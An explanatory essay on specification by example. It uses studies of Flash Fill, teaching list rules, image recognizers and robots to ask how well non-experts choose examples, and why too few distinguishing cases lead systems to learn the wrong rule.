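# Can non-experts specify what they want through a few examples?

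## What is specification by example?

In specification by example, a user tells a computer system what to do by giving it a few examples of the result they want, and the system works out the general rule. It mainly serves non-experts, who know what they want but have no training in programming or machine learning. In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues put the share of end users without programming expertise at 99%.

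Several rules usually fit the same few examples, so the system has to pick one. If it picks the wrong one, the error may appear only in a case the user never checks.

### The forms that examples take

The most familiar version is Flash Fill, a Microsoft Excel feature that fills in a column after the user has typed one or two of its cells. In Microsoft's instructions, column A holds first names and column B last names. The user types one full name in column C and starts on the next, and Excel previews the rest of the column. Each example the user gives is an input together with its output. People also use this form unprompted. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) studied spreadsheet help forums and found that most novices described the program they wanted with one or more input-output examples and nothing else. The experts who answered often needed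 several rounds of messages, over several days, to find out what the novice meant.

Someone using a personal content filter labels posts by hiding some and keeping others, and expects the filter to identify what the hidden ones have in common.

The natural way to give a robot an example is to demonstrate the task. A person might guide the robot's arm as it carries a cup across a desk, keeping it well away from a laptop. Office software now accepts demonstrations too. Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's Claude app that lets subscribers record their screen while they narrate a task, so that Claude can repeat it later. A demonstration contains the steps as well as the result. Gantenbein's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge* compares it to teaching someone to make a pizza step by step, and compares an input-output example to showing them a picture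 of a pizza. Dana Angluin and C. H. Smith proved in 1983 that some concepts can be learned from demonstrations of an algorithm but not from input-output pairs alone, according to Maulsby and Turransky's *A Programming by Demonstration Chronology*. Still, the path of the robot's arm doesn't show whether the person was avoiding the laptop or the edge of the desk.

The last form is a choice between two options. An assistant drafts two replies to a message, the user sends the shorter one, and the assistant treats that choice as evidence of what the user will want in later replies. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) describes storage that lets an AI agent keep preferences and past actions from one session to the next, so a choice made in March can shape a draft in June. The assistant learns which reply the user preferred, but not whether the reason was its length, its tone or a single phrase.

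### Three emails and seven rules

A few examples can fit many different rules. For example, a user marks three emails as urgent, and all three come from the user's manager, mention a deadline and are short. Each of these properties is a feature, meaning one aspect of a case that a rule may depend on. One simple kind of rule lists one or more of these three features and classifies an email as urgent if it has every feature listed. There are 2³ − 1 = 7 such rules, and all seven classify the three marked emails correctly. They are the candidate rules, meaning the rules that agree with every example so far.

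Now a new email arrives. It is short and mentions a deadline, but it comes from a colleague.

| Features the rule requires | The three marked emails | The colleague's email |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | urgent | not urgent |
| Deadline | urgent | urgent |
| Short | urgent | urgent |
| Manager, deadline | urgent | not urgent |
| Manager, short | urgent | not urgent |
| Deadline, short | urgent | urgent |
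| Manager, deadline, short | urgent | not urgent |

Three candidate rules classify the email as urgent and four do not. The examples don't determine which classification is right, so how to treat this email is underspecified.

More examples of the same kind do not help. Three yes-or-no features divide all possible emails into eight types. All seven rules give the same answer for emails with all three features and for emails with none. When an email has two of the features, three rules mark it as urgent and four do not. When it has only one, one rule marks it as urgent and six do not. The user's examples all have all three features, so a fourth short email from the manager about a deadline removes no rules. An example from any of the other six types would remove some. If the user marks a *long* email from the manager about a deadline as urgent, the four rules that require shortness are eliminated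 and three remain. Such an email is a distinguishing example, a case on which the candidate rules give different answers. Some systems search for one to ask the user about.

Seven is also a very low count, because real emails share many more than three features, such as the hour they arrived, the lack of an attachment and the language. Ten shared features would give 1,023 rules of the same simple kind. The number is far larger for systems that write programs from examples, and Mayer and colleagues mention 10³⁰ as a possible size for the set of programs that fit.

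Gulwani, Harris and Singh list some of the ways to extract "706" from the phone number 425-706-7709. A program can take the second number, the second-to-last block of letters or digits, or everything between the first hyphen and the last. All three return "706" for that phone number, but for 1-425-706-7709 they return "425", "706" and "425-706" respectively.

Sometimes an example is ambiguous by coincidence. Sumit Gulwani, the Microsoft researcher behind Flash Fill, gave Gantenbein the case of a user who turns "Rick Rashid" into "Rashid, R." The R could be the initial of either name, so "Ada Lovelace" further down the column could become "Lovelace, A." or "Lovelace, L.", and nothing in the user's example favours the first. A person would hardly notice the ambiguity, because people know how names are usually abbreviated.

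Labelled items have the same gap, which Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) call task ambiguity in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*. In their example, an image classifier is trained only on red squares and blue circles. Colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the examples don't determine the intended label for a blue square.

### Why a system needs a bias

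The email case allowed only rules that require a list of features. Without that restriction, a rule could label each of the eight types of email "urgent" or "not urgent" in any combination. The user's examples fix the label for one type, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 rules that fit the examples. For each of the other seven types, 64 of these rules label it urgent and 64 do not, so the examples alone give no guidance about any type the user has not shown.

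When the examples fit more than one rule, a system's choice depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some candidate rules over others. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). A system needs a bias to generalize at all, so the practical question is whether its bias matches what the user has in mind.

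A few examples are often enough to specify a task. Flash Fill's developers aimed to get the user's intent right from one example in most cases, and almost never to need more than two or three. *Inductive Programming Meets the Real World* (Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2015) explains that so few can be enough because the user and the system share background knowledge, such as that a column of dates should end up in one format. It is much less clear what shared knowledge would let a system identify which emails a particular person considers urgent. Personal preferences are therefore probably harder to specify by example, even when the rule behind them is simpler than a date conversion.

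### A perfect fit and a wrong rule

Suppose the user in the email case wants every message from the manager flagged, whatever its length or subject, but the system has settled on the rule that requires all three features. Next week the manager sends ten emails, four of them short and about a deadline. The system flags those four and misses the other six. This is misgeneralization, behaviour on new cases that fits the examples but not what the user wanted. The wrong rule and the right rule both scored perfectly on the examples. A perfect score eliminates the rules that don't fit the examples, but it doesn't show which of the remaining rules the user wants. The harm depends on which emails the manager sends. If the manager wrote only short notes about deadlines, the wrong rule would never cause an error.

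Now suppose the user checks the system in the obvious way, by opening the folder of flagged emails. It contains four messages from the manager, all of them urgent. The six that the system missed are in the ordinary inbox. This kind of misgeneralization is hidden, meaning that it shows up neither in the examples nor in the checks the user makes before relying on the system. If the rule had been too broad and flagged, say, every short email, the folder would have filled with trivial messages and the user would have noticed within the hour. So whether an error stays hidden depends as much on how the user checks as on the rule.

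Mayer and colleagues cite John Walkenbach, who writes Excel textbooks. He liked the concept of Excel's Flash Fill but expected it to produce "lots of bad data". Most of the extracted data would be fine, he wrote, but a user who did not go through the results "very carefully" could miss the exceptions. But a user with four thousand rows turns to Flash Fill to avoid examining them one by one.

### Mistaken, incomplete or undecided

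When an email ends up in the wrong place, the cause may lie in any of three quite different failures.

A mistaken example can eliminate the right rule. If the user who cares only about the manager's messages accidentally marks a colleague's short email about a deadline, all four rules that require the manager drop out, including the right one. The system carries on with three wrong rules and no sign of trouble. The failure is more visible if the user marks an email with none of the three features, because then no candidate rule survives. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) reports this behaviour in SMARTedit, a text editor that learned repetitive edits from demonstrations. After one faulty example, the editor stopped making predictions, and the user could only start over. The same thing happened when the examples were correct but the editor could not express the rule behind them, so the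 user could not tell which problem had occurred.

The second failure is an incomplete set of examples. The user marks every example correctly but leaves out cases that matter. Halbert's *Programming by Example* (1984) described this problem in recorded office tasks, where the user works on certain data while recording but does not necessarily tell the system why they chose that data. OpenAI addresses the same gap by advising users of its recording tool to add the "hidden preferences that matter" after recording, such as naming conventions and decision points. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that users can tell which preferences the recording missed. More examples would in principle fix this failure, but Lau notes that users are rarely willing to give more than a handful.

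The third is a preference that the user does not yet have. Suppose the manager forwards a long document with a deadline four months away. The user may never have thought about whether that is urgent, in which case no earlier examples could have conveyed the answer, because there was none. Strictly speaking, the system cannot misgeneralize here either, since misgeneralizing means departing from what the user wanted. Asking the user might prompt them to decide, but they might also make up an answer on the spot that they would not repeat a week later.

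A mistaken example needs to be corrected, an incomplete set needs a different kind of example, and an undecided user needs time to think. A system that receives only the user's marks cannot directly determine which of these problems is present.

### From Pygmalion to few-shot prompts

The idea dates back to 1975, when David Canfield Smith completed Pygmalion, which Maulsby and Turransky list as the first system for programming by demonstration. To define the factorial function (the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to a given number), the programmer picked a number such as 6 and worked out the answer on the screen while the system recorded the steps. The programmer still had to think about other cases. The recorded program would eventually reach 1, so the programmer had to add a test for that value, even though 6 was obviously not 1. Smith writes in *Pygmalion* that "choosing good examples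 is an art". The examples should include both typical values and boundary cases, and Pygmalion did not help the programmer choose them.

Through the 1980s researchers built dozens of such systems. TED, from 1983, inferred text transformations from input-output examples, much as Flash Fill did thirty years later, and NODDY applied the approach to robots in 1985. Halbert's SmallStar recorded a user's actions in a simulated office system and replayed them, on the principle "Do What I Did". Halbert called this programming by example, but the term now usually has the narrower meaning of producing a program automatically from a user's input-output pairs. Few of these systems were used outside the laboratory. In 2008 Lau wrote that none of the technologies had yet been widely adopted, and blamed poor usability.

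Mayer and colleagues describe Flash Fill, which shipped with Excel 2013, as the first mass-market product of its kind. It grew out of a question that Gulwani could not answer. According to Gantenbein, the passenger next to Gulwani on a flight in December 2009 asked him how to merge a column of first names with a column of last names in Excel.

Language models then made examples useful for almost any task that involves text. A few-shot prompt gives the model a handful of worked examples. LangChain's developer guide *Few-shot prompting* traces the technique to the 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Flash Fill searches for a small program and runs it on the remaining rows, but a model with a few-shot prompt need not write a program, so there may be no explicit rule to inspect. Examples can still be ambiguous. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* tells users to accompany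 examples with clear instructions, since models might otherwise pick up unintended patterns. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current models, gives the same warning. It recommends varied examples that cover edge cases, so users need to know what those cases are.

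## Which examples do non-experts choose?

Non-experts mostly choose clear, typical examples, often more than a system would need. They seldom include the unusual cases that would distinguish their intended rule from other candidate rules. The most direct evidence comes from programming by example. In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) asked people to teach a computer simple rules through examples, then measured how well the resulting programs worked.

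### Six rules about lists

Of the 39 participants, 14 had no background in computer science. The other 25 had a computer science background but no expertise in machine learning or in systems that write programs. Each person read descriptions of six rules about lists of numbers and wrote up to ten examples of each, giving an input and its correct output. The instructions asked for as few examples as the person thought "necessary to teach the concept to a computer". Participants did not know what kind of system would learn from their examples, and they never saw what it learned. For comparison, a postgraduate researcher who knew the systems and their algorithms also wrote a set of examples for every rule.

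Hocquette and colleagues gave each set of examples to five systems. Four search for a program that fits the examples, and the fifth is a small version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a language model trained on code. They then tested each resulting program on 2,000 new cases, on which a system that had learned nothing would score 50%. The table uses each participant's best result from the five systems and shows the average accuracy followed by the standard deviation.

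| Rule to teach | No computer science background | Computer science background |
|---|---|---|
| Return the last element | 89% ± 21 | 93% ± 17 |
| Return the number of elements | 100% ± 0 | 94% ± 16 |
| Add a given number at the end | 95% ± 11 | 95% ± 14 |
| Return the largest element | 96% ± 13 | 79% ± 24 |
| Remove the first *k* elements | 92% ± 18 | 66% ± 23 |
| Decide whether the list is in ascending order | 85% ± 17 | 74% ± 19 |

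The researcher's examples led to a perfect program for all six rules, so sufficient examples exist. The non-experts matched that only on the rule about the number of elements. A background in computer science did not help. The differences between the two groups were not statistically significant on any rule, and the computer scientists' averages were lower on the last three.

The table overstates how well everyone would do in practice, because an ordinary user has only one system and doesn't have a set of 2,000 answers for picking the best of five.

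### What an average of 89% means

Most sets of examples led either to a perfect program or to one that scored 50%, with only a few in between, so hardly anyone ended up with a program that had the average score. If 11 of the 14 non-experts had taught "return the last element" perfectly and the other three had ended at 50%, the average would be 89% and the standard deviation 21 points, exactly as in the table. Similarly, 8 perfect programs and 17 that scored 50% among the 25 computer scientists would produce the 66% ± 23 for removing the first *k* elements.

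Ascending order was the exception. None of the 14 non-experts taught it perfectly, compared with 3 of the 25 computer scientists, but 11 of the non-experts reached at least 70% and 7 reached at least 90%. These near misses are probably worse for a user than a complete failure, because a program that is right nine times out of ten will usually pass if the user tries it on two or three lists.

### Correct examples that teach the wrong rule

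Some of the low scores came from mistaken examples. One non-expert misread the rule about removing the first *k* elements and gave examples that kept those elements and removed the rest. When Hocquette and colleagues removed all the mistaken examples, the non-experts' average on that rule rose from 92% to 99%. Their average on the ascending order rule changed only from 85% to 84%, so most of the errors on that rule occurred even with correct examples.

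One participant gave two examples of "return the last element", both using lists of four elements. Suppose the lists were [3, 8, 5, 2] with the answer 2, and [7, 1, 9, 4] with the answer 4. Both "return the last element" and "return the fourth element" fit these examples. The system chose "return the fourth element" because that rule is simpler for it to express. A program can get the fourth element by discarding three elements and taking the next one, but to get the last element of a list of any length, it needs a step that repeats until the list runs out. The simpler program fails on almost any list that doesn't have exactly four elements.

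A third list with five elements would have been a distinguishing example. The researcher used only two lists, one with six elements and one empty. "Return the sixth element" takes more steps to express than "return the last element", so the system's preference for simple programs now led it to the right rule.

The examples for ascending order show the same problem in more detail. The table shows two participants' examples next to the researcher's, which come from an earlier version of the paper (Hocquette, Langer and colleagues, 2024).

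| Who gave the examples | Lists marked as in order | Lists marked as out of order | Rule the system learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | [1, 3, 6, 9, 14, 18], [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], [0, 1] | [3, 1, 12, 2, 7] | The first element is less than 2 |
| Second participant | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], [0, 0, 0, 0, 1] | [5, 4, 3, 2, 1], [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] | The second element is at least as large as the first |
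| Researcher | [1, 2, 4, 9, 13, 26, 39, 42], [22, 32, 45, 48, 56, 68, 73, 88], [ ] | [1, 2, 4, 9, 26, 25, 39, 42] | Ascending order |

The first participant started the ordered lists with low numbers, as most people would. All three begin with 0 or 1, and the disordered list begins with 3, so the first element alone is enough to distinguish them. The resulting program rejects the ordered list [5, 6, 7] and accepts the disordered list [1, 9, 2].

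The second participant was more careful and included an edge case, a list with repeated numbers. But in both disordered lists, the first two numbers are already out of order, so a program that compares only those two numbers fits all four examples. That program would wrongly accept [1, 2, 9, 4]. On a test made up half of ordered lists and half of shuffled ones, it would accept all of the ordered lists and reject about half of the shuffled ones, scoring roughly 75%, well above the 50% expected by chance.

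The only fault in the researcher's disordered list is in the middle, where 26 comes before 25. Its first two numbers are in order, which eliminates the second participant's rule. One of the ordered lists starts at 22, which eliminates the first participant's rule.

### Number and variety

Both groups of participants gave more examples than the researcher did on all six rules, so they did not give too few. For the largest element, the non-experts gave 6.7 examples on average and the researcher gave 3.

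Non-experts' lists were shorter and more alike than the researcher's. For the largest-element task, the researcher used lists of 14, 12 and 0 elements, while at least three quarters of the participants' lists had fewer than seven. For the ascending-order task, three quarters of the numbers that non-experts typed were below 20, while half of the researcher's were between 8 and 43. Short lists of small numbers are easy to think up, but they are more likely to share a pattern by accident. Adding another list of the same kind eliminates few candidate rules. Hocquette and colleagues conclude that the quality of examples matters more than their number.

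They also compared the participants' lists with random lists, each paired with its correct output. With only two examples, the systems did significantly better on random lists of up to 100 elements than on the non-experts' lists. With three or ten examples, there was no significant difference for non-experts. The computer scientists' lists did worse than random ones with two examples and again with ten. In the ten-example comparison, the random lists that did better had the same distribution of lengths as the participants' lists, so length can't explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that random numbers rarely form a second pattern that also fits.

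The comparison with the researcher is harder to interpret. One person's examples can show that sufficient examples exist, but not how well experts do in general, and this person had studied the learning algorithms being used. The participants also had no chance to respond to the results, whereas a Flash Fill user sees the column fill up and can correct a cell that looks wrong.

None of the five systems, including the language model DeepSeek-Coder-V2, consistently learned the intended rules from the participants' examples. In a sample exchange from the earlier version of the paper, even the researcher's examples misled the model. For the rule "return the last element", the researcher gave the list [72, 88, 23, 92, 63, 100] with the answer 100. That number is also the largest in the list, and the model wrote a Python program that returns the largest number. The same list was sufficient for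 a system with a different inductive bias. Ordinary users don't know which bias a system has, so they can't choose examples to suit it.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 dates from 2024, and the version in the study is tiny by current standards. Stronger models are probably better at recognizing conventional rules, but the example still would not help them choose between "last" and "largest".

Newer evidence on language models supports the same conclusion. For *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), researchers wrote two pools of ten labelled examples for each of two tasks. The examples in the first pool fitted several plausible rules, while those in the second came closer to identifying a single rule. Models were given prompts containing two, four or eight examples from one pool. They were more accurate with examples from the second pool than with the same number from the first, and the gap generally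 widened as the number of examples grew. Because researchers wrote both pools, the test measures how much poorly chosen examples reduce accuracy, but not how often ordinary users choose such examples.

### Why people start with the clearest cases

The preference for typical cases also appears when people teach in person. In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu had 31 people at the University of Wisconsin–Madison teach a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants first laid out photo cards along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and labelled each "graspable" or "not graspable". Then they held up cards for the robot, using as few as they felt necessary. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, but the participants did not know that.

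Two cards are enough in principle, because the rule is a threshold along the ruler. The last ungraspable object before it and the first graspable object after it determine the label of every other card. Participants used about eight cards on average, and as many as 15. Twenty of them started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with some other card. Nobody started near the threshold. When asked why, most participants said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

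Three people showed the robot only graspable objects. Those examples don't show where the threshold lies, or whether any objects are ungraspable. All three were in the half of participants who could speak freely to the robot, and they explained aloud why each object was graspable. They may have felt that these explanations made counterexamples unnecessary.

Clear examples are a sensible start if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. Khan and colleagues showed this for a simple learner. Each object has *d* features with values between 0 and 1, and is graspable if its first feature is above ½. The other features don't matter. The learner considers rules that put a threshold on any single feature, and picks one at random from those that fit the examples so far.

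The teacher now shows one graspable object, with value *a* on the feature that matters, and one ungraspable object, with value *b*. Any threshold between *b* and *a* on that feature fits. On each of the other features, any threshold between the two objects' values fits as well. If *c* is the total length of these irrelevant intervals, the learner's expected error is

R = [(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

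This is smallest when *a* = (√(*c*² + 2*c*) − *c* + 1) / 2 and *b* = 1 − *a*. With no irrelevant features, *c* is 0 and the best *a* is ½, so the teacher should start at the threshold. With ten features, *c* is 3 on average and the best *a* is 0.94, close to the most graspable object possible. A rule about an irrelevant feature is wrong half the time. A wide gap between *a* and *b* lets more rules about the relevant feature fit the examples, so the learner is less likely to pick a rule about an irrelevant one.

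The advantage fades quickly because every further example eliminates many of the irrelevant rules, so the teacher should then choose examples closer to the threshold. With ten features, the formulas give a best *a* of about 0.82 for the second pair of examples, 0.70 for the third and 0.61 for the fourth. Participants who began with the two extremes moved closer to the threshold as they went on, much as they should under the model.

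The model makes strong assumptions about the learner, but its assumption about the teacher matters more here. It assumes that irrelevant features vary randomly from one example to the next, so accidental patterns quickly disappear. After four graspable and four ungraspable objects, the chance that a given irrelevant feature still separates the two groups is 2 in 70, or about 3%. But in the first participant's lists, the first element was low in every ordered list and higher in the disordered one. If someone's habits make an irrelevant feature vary with the label, the pattern will remain however many examples they give.

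### What else is in the picture

Photographs contain many irrelevant features, most of which the photographer rarely thinks about. For *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Only one reported extensive knowledge of machine learning. Each worker picked three similar objects at home, such as three spice jars, and took 30 photos of each to train an image recognizer. The researchers asked for a recognizer that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone", and offered a bonus for a robust one. A good set of photos would therefore vary in distance, viewpoint, background and light.

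Most workers understood part of this. In the first round of training, 77 of them varied something, usually the distance (65) or the viewpoint (63). Fewer varied the background (39) or the lighting (19), and only 11 varied all four. The remaining 23 workers took 30 more or less interchangeable photos of each object. Five of them said they had aimed for consistency, which one described as "Keeping the pictures the same". Consistency is useful in this kind of teaching if it means treating the three objects alike, but these workers took it to mean repeating much the same photo.

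Nearly every worker photographed the logo or label, which appeared in about 85% of a typical worker's pictures. This is the clearest view of a spice jar, just as a toothbrush is a clear example of a graspable object. Some workers expected the recognizer to read the name on the packet, which it could not do, though many current models can read text in a photo.

Uneven variation was also common. Forty-seven workers varied their photos for one or two of the objects but not all three. If someone photographs the cumin in several rooms but the curry always on the stove, the recognizer can learn to identify curry by the stove. One worker suspected a mix-up like this, in which the recognizer was "confused by the curry because of the black stove background", which resembled the black cap on the cumin.

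Accidental patterns like these show up when someone else uses the system. In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues (2021) had 14 children aged 7 to 13 train image classifiers through a webcam with Google's Teachable Machine. Most of the children taught it to tell origami shapes apart, using 61 images per category on average, and then they swapped classifiers.

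One girl had trained her classifier with her own face and shirt visible behind the origami. When a boy tried it with his face in the picture, it switched erratically between categories. Another boy had worn a blue coat while he showed the camera a blue shape, and the predictions depended on the coat. He started over eight times, and adding examples did not fix the problem. A third boy had trained his classifier on his face together with the origami, and it became unsteady when an adult tried it. He made it steady by using a sticker for each category and covering the whole camera with it, which removed the background. The classifier was then easy to use, but it recognized colours instead of origami.

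Each child's face, clothes and seat had stayed much the same during training and testing, so the child had no reason to notice them. The swap changed all of these at once, but not the origami. The study was small and exploratory, the children had experience of design sessions, and adults sometimes pointed out the pattern to them. It is good evidence of how accidental patterns arise, but not of how common they are.

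Trying again did not help much either. Hong and colleagues told their workers what the recognizer was for, let them test it, and then had them retrain it from scratch, with a larger bonus for doing better. Without further guidance, most of them took the same kinds of pictures again. Before retraining, 22 workers wrote that they would add more variation, and 13 of those 22 introduced a new kind. Across all 100 workers, the only significant change in variety was that fewer varied the background than the first time. The average recognition score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 both times. That score is hard to interpret, because the workers took their own test photos, which were even less varied than their training photos. The workers also had no personal use for the recognizer, so someone who relied on it every day might have taken more trouble.

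## Can people, or the systems they teach, learn to use examples better?

People choose better examples when someone tells them which examples the system needs. Practice alone may change little. The workers who retrained their image recognizers mostly took the same kinds of photos again. Another approach is to design the system to treat every example as a deliberate choice and draw conclusions from it. Both approaches have worked in experiments, but the second can lead to wrong conclusions when users pick examples without much thought.

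### The smallest sufficient set

Machine teaching is the study of how to pick the best examples for a learner, often as few as possible, when the teacher already knows the rule. The user who wants every email from the manager flagged could eliminate six of the seven candidate rules about manager, deadline and shortness by marking as urgent a single long email from the manager that has no deadline. Those six rules all require a deadline or shortness, so none of them fits that example.

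Other rules take more examples. If an urgent email must have all three features, the smallest sufficient set is three emails marked "not urgent", each missing only one feature, and each a different one. The teaching dimension of a set of rules is the number of examples that its hardest rule requires when the teacher chooses perfectly. It is 3 for this set, because none of the seven rules needs more than three examples.

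### Instructions for choosing examples

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, turned this theory into instructions for ordinary people. Workers on Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot to recognize a type of cartoon face by composing faces on the screen and submitting them as examples. In the largest version, each face had 16 features with two possible values. An angry face had raised outer brows and a downturned mouth, and the other 14 features did not matter. The instructions had three steps:

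1. Show the robot one angry face.
2. Switch every feature that doesn't matter, and show the result, which is still an angry face.
3. Switch one feature that does matter, and show the result as a face that is not angry. Switch it back, and do the same for each of the other features that matter.

After the first angry face, 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules fit, because an angry face could require any combination of the 16 features. The second angry face shares only its brows and mouth with the first, which leaves four rules. The two faces that are not angry reduce these to two and then to one. In general, if *r* of the features matter, *r* + 2 examples are enough.

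Of the 80 people who taught without these instructions, 17 gave examples that ruled out every rule but the right one. With the instructions, 41 of 80 did. Cakmak and Thomaz also measured the robot's accuracy once it had seen the minimum number of examples needed to teach the rule. Accuracy averaged 39% without instructions and 82% with them. The robot answered "Not sure" unless all the rules that still fit the examples gave the same answer, so it left the other faces unclassified rather than misclassifying them. The participants knew the rule, the screen highlighted the features that mattered, and the software labelled each face correctly, so the uninstructed group failed only at choosing examples.

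Many people in the instructed group failed too. Although 57 of the 80 reported no problems, only 17 followed the steps perfectly, so at least 40 people made mistakes without noticing. Step 3 caused most of the trouble, because participants had to remember which features they had already switched.

These instructions also require a lot of the user. Someone who can list every feature that matters could tick them on a form instead, and nobody can list every irrelevant feature of an email. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore tried looser advice, telling people to make the positive examples as different from one another as possible and the negative ones almost positive. On the face task, this worked better than no advice but not as well as the three steps, and some people did not know when to stop giving examples.

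In another task, 40 participants taught a system to tell polar bears from other animals by choosing examples from 50 photos. The system compared only colours, so other animals in snow were useful near misses. Participants who had received the looser advice chose more of these, and their classifiers were more accurate after five examples, though both groups' classifiers ended close to perfect. The advised participants also often chose one panda that resembles a polar bear to a person but not to a system that compares colours. Users can look for near misses, but they judge similarity by the features that people notice.

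### When practice is enough

People learn to teach some systems more easily than others. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues, 2021), 800 Mechanical Turk workers taught a system to reproduce coloured maps by clicking eight points on each map. Each click gave the system the colour at that point. After every click, the workers saw the system's current boundaries and a score, but nobody told them how the system learned.

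Half of the participants taught a nearest-neighbour system, which gives every spot the colour of the closest clicked point. They improved over the 12 maps. Those who could see their earlier clicks did better than random clicking from the second map onwards, and those who could not did so from the seventh. The other half taught a decision tree, which divides the map with if-then rules. When they could see their earlier clicks, they did better than random clicking from the start, but their lead did not grow significantly with practice.

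Practice was unusually informative because the maps let participants see every error the system made, whereas someone using an email filter sees only the messages they happen to open.

### Training people to demonstrate

Demonstrations add a difficulty because the user has to perform each example. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) trained people to teach a robot arm to move to a target point from anywhere in its workspace. One experiment used a simulated arm and another used a real one. Each had 32 participants with no background in robotics. The system picked a few positions for the arm, and for each one the participant gave an arrow showing how the arm should move. The system used these arrows to calculate a controller, a formula that converts the arm's current state into its next movement.

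Participants first taught two skills without help: reaching a point and reaching a line. They then taught the first skill eight more times. After each demonstration, half of them saw the correct arrow next to their own, while the control group did not. Finally, everyone taught both skills again without help. The measure of error was the distance between the learned controller's parameters θ̃ and the target controller's parameters θ:

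E = √ Σ (θ̃ᵢ − θᵢ)²

By the eighth guided round, while participants could still see the correct arrows, the error had fallen by 69.40% for the simulated arm and 88.26% for the real one. After the arrows disappeared, the error for the simulated arm was 51.47% below its starting level, which is a better estimate of what people had learned. On reaching a line, a skill they had not practised, the error fell by 50.03% for the simulated arm and 77.34% for the real one. The control groups showed no comparable improvement.

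This training taught people which arrow to draw at positions the system had already chosen, so it did not teach them to choose examples. Untrained participants tended to draw long arrows towards the target, and most of the control group later varied the direction but not the length. The real arm's target controller covers a fifth of the remaining distance at each step, so the arrows should get shorter as the arm gets closer. The training therefore corrects mistaken examples but does not help with an incomplete set. It also requires someone to have already written down the target controller in numbers, so a participant who drew long arrows because they wanted a fast arm would have counted as a bad teacher.

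In a follow-up study, *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), 20 novices taught a robot arm by scoring its movements, and half of them saw the ideal score beside their own as training. This training improved the robot's learning by 89% on the practised skill and 70% on another. But the ideal score for the practised skill depended only on the arm's distance from the target and the size of the movement. One very large movement reached the target but got the lowest score, −100, because the scoring discouraged large movements. People can learn a rule like this from feedback, but they could hardly guess it from knowing where the arm should go.

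### Why this example?

People usually expect a listener to notice what they chose to say. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) illustrates this with three cartoon faces: one plain, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. If a speaker refers to one of them as "glasses", a listener will probably pick the face with only glasses, because a speaker who meant the one with the hat would have said "hat".

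A system can interpret examples in the same way, which is called pedagogical reasoning. The calculation starts with a literal learner, *L*₀, which considers only whether each rule *r* fits the example *e*. A teacher, *T*, then chooses examples in proportion to how well they would lead the literal learner to the right rule. Finally, a pedagogical learner, *L*₁, uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the teacher's choice:

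L₀(r | e) ∝ P(r) if r fits e, otherwise 0

T(e | r) ∝ L₀(r | e)

L₁(r | e) ∝ P(r) × T(e | r)

Here *P*(*r*) is the probability of the rule before any examples, and ∝ means "in proportion to".

Suppose two rules are equally likely. Under the broad rule, every email from the manager is urgent, while under the narrow rule, only those that mention a deadline are. The user can mark one of three emails from the manager as urgent. A short email and a long one both mention a deadline, so marking either as urgent fits both rules. The third doesn't mention a deadline, so marking it as urgent fits only the broad rule.

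The literal learner gives each rule a probability of ½ after seeing either deadline email, and gives the broad rule a probability of 1 after seeing the third email. A teacher with the broad rule therefore weights the three emails ½, ½ and 1. These weights total 2, so the teacher picks the emails with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½. A teacher with the narrow rule can use only the two deadline emails, and picks each with probability ½.

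| Email marked urgent | Chance of this choice under the broad rule | Chance under the narrow rule | Pedagogical learner's probability for the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with a deadline | ¼ | ½ | ⅔ |
| Long, with a deadline | ¼ | ½ | ⅔ |
| No deadline | ½ | 0 | 0 |

When the user marks the short deadline email, the pedagogical learner compares the probability of that choice under the broad rule (¼) with its probability under the narrow rule (½), and gives the narrow rule a probability of ⅔. The email fits both rules equally well, so the rise from ½ to ⅔ comes entirely from the assumption that a user with the broad rule would often have picked the email without a deadline.

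### Examples written for a friend

*Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) studied whether people choose examples this helpfully. Mechanical Turk workers were asked to teach a friend four rules about strings of characters, and the study kept data from 39 workers. One rule required a string to consist of three or more a's, another to consist of exactly five digits, another to end in *s*, and the last to have square brackets around it. Programmers write such rules as regular expressions, which are formulas for patterns in text. Most of the workers had never used regular expressions, so they read the rules in plain English and wrote strings that matched or did not match.

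Many of the examples came in contrasting pairs. One worker wrote that "[dog]" matches the bracket rule and "dog" does not, and another followed "12345" with "1234A". When Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that differed by only a couple of characters, they found an average of 3.27 groups per set, fewer than the roughly 5 expected by chance. The workers mislabelled 6.6% of the strings.

These non-experts chose distinguishing examples more readily than the people who taught rules about lists. Teaching a friend instead of a computer may have helped, but the kind of rule probably mattered too. "Exactly five digits" suggests trying a string with a letter in it, whereas "return the last element" does not suggest varying the length of the list. Even so, some workers gave only one example, such as "aaa", or only three matching strings.

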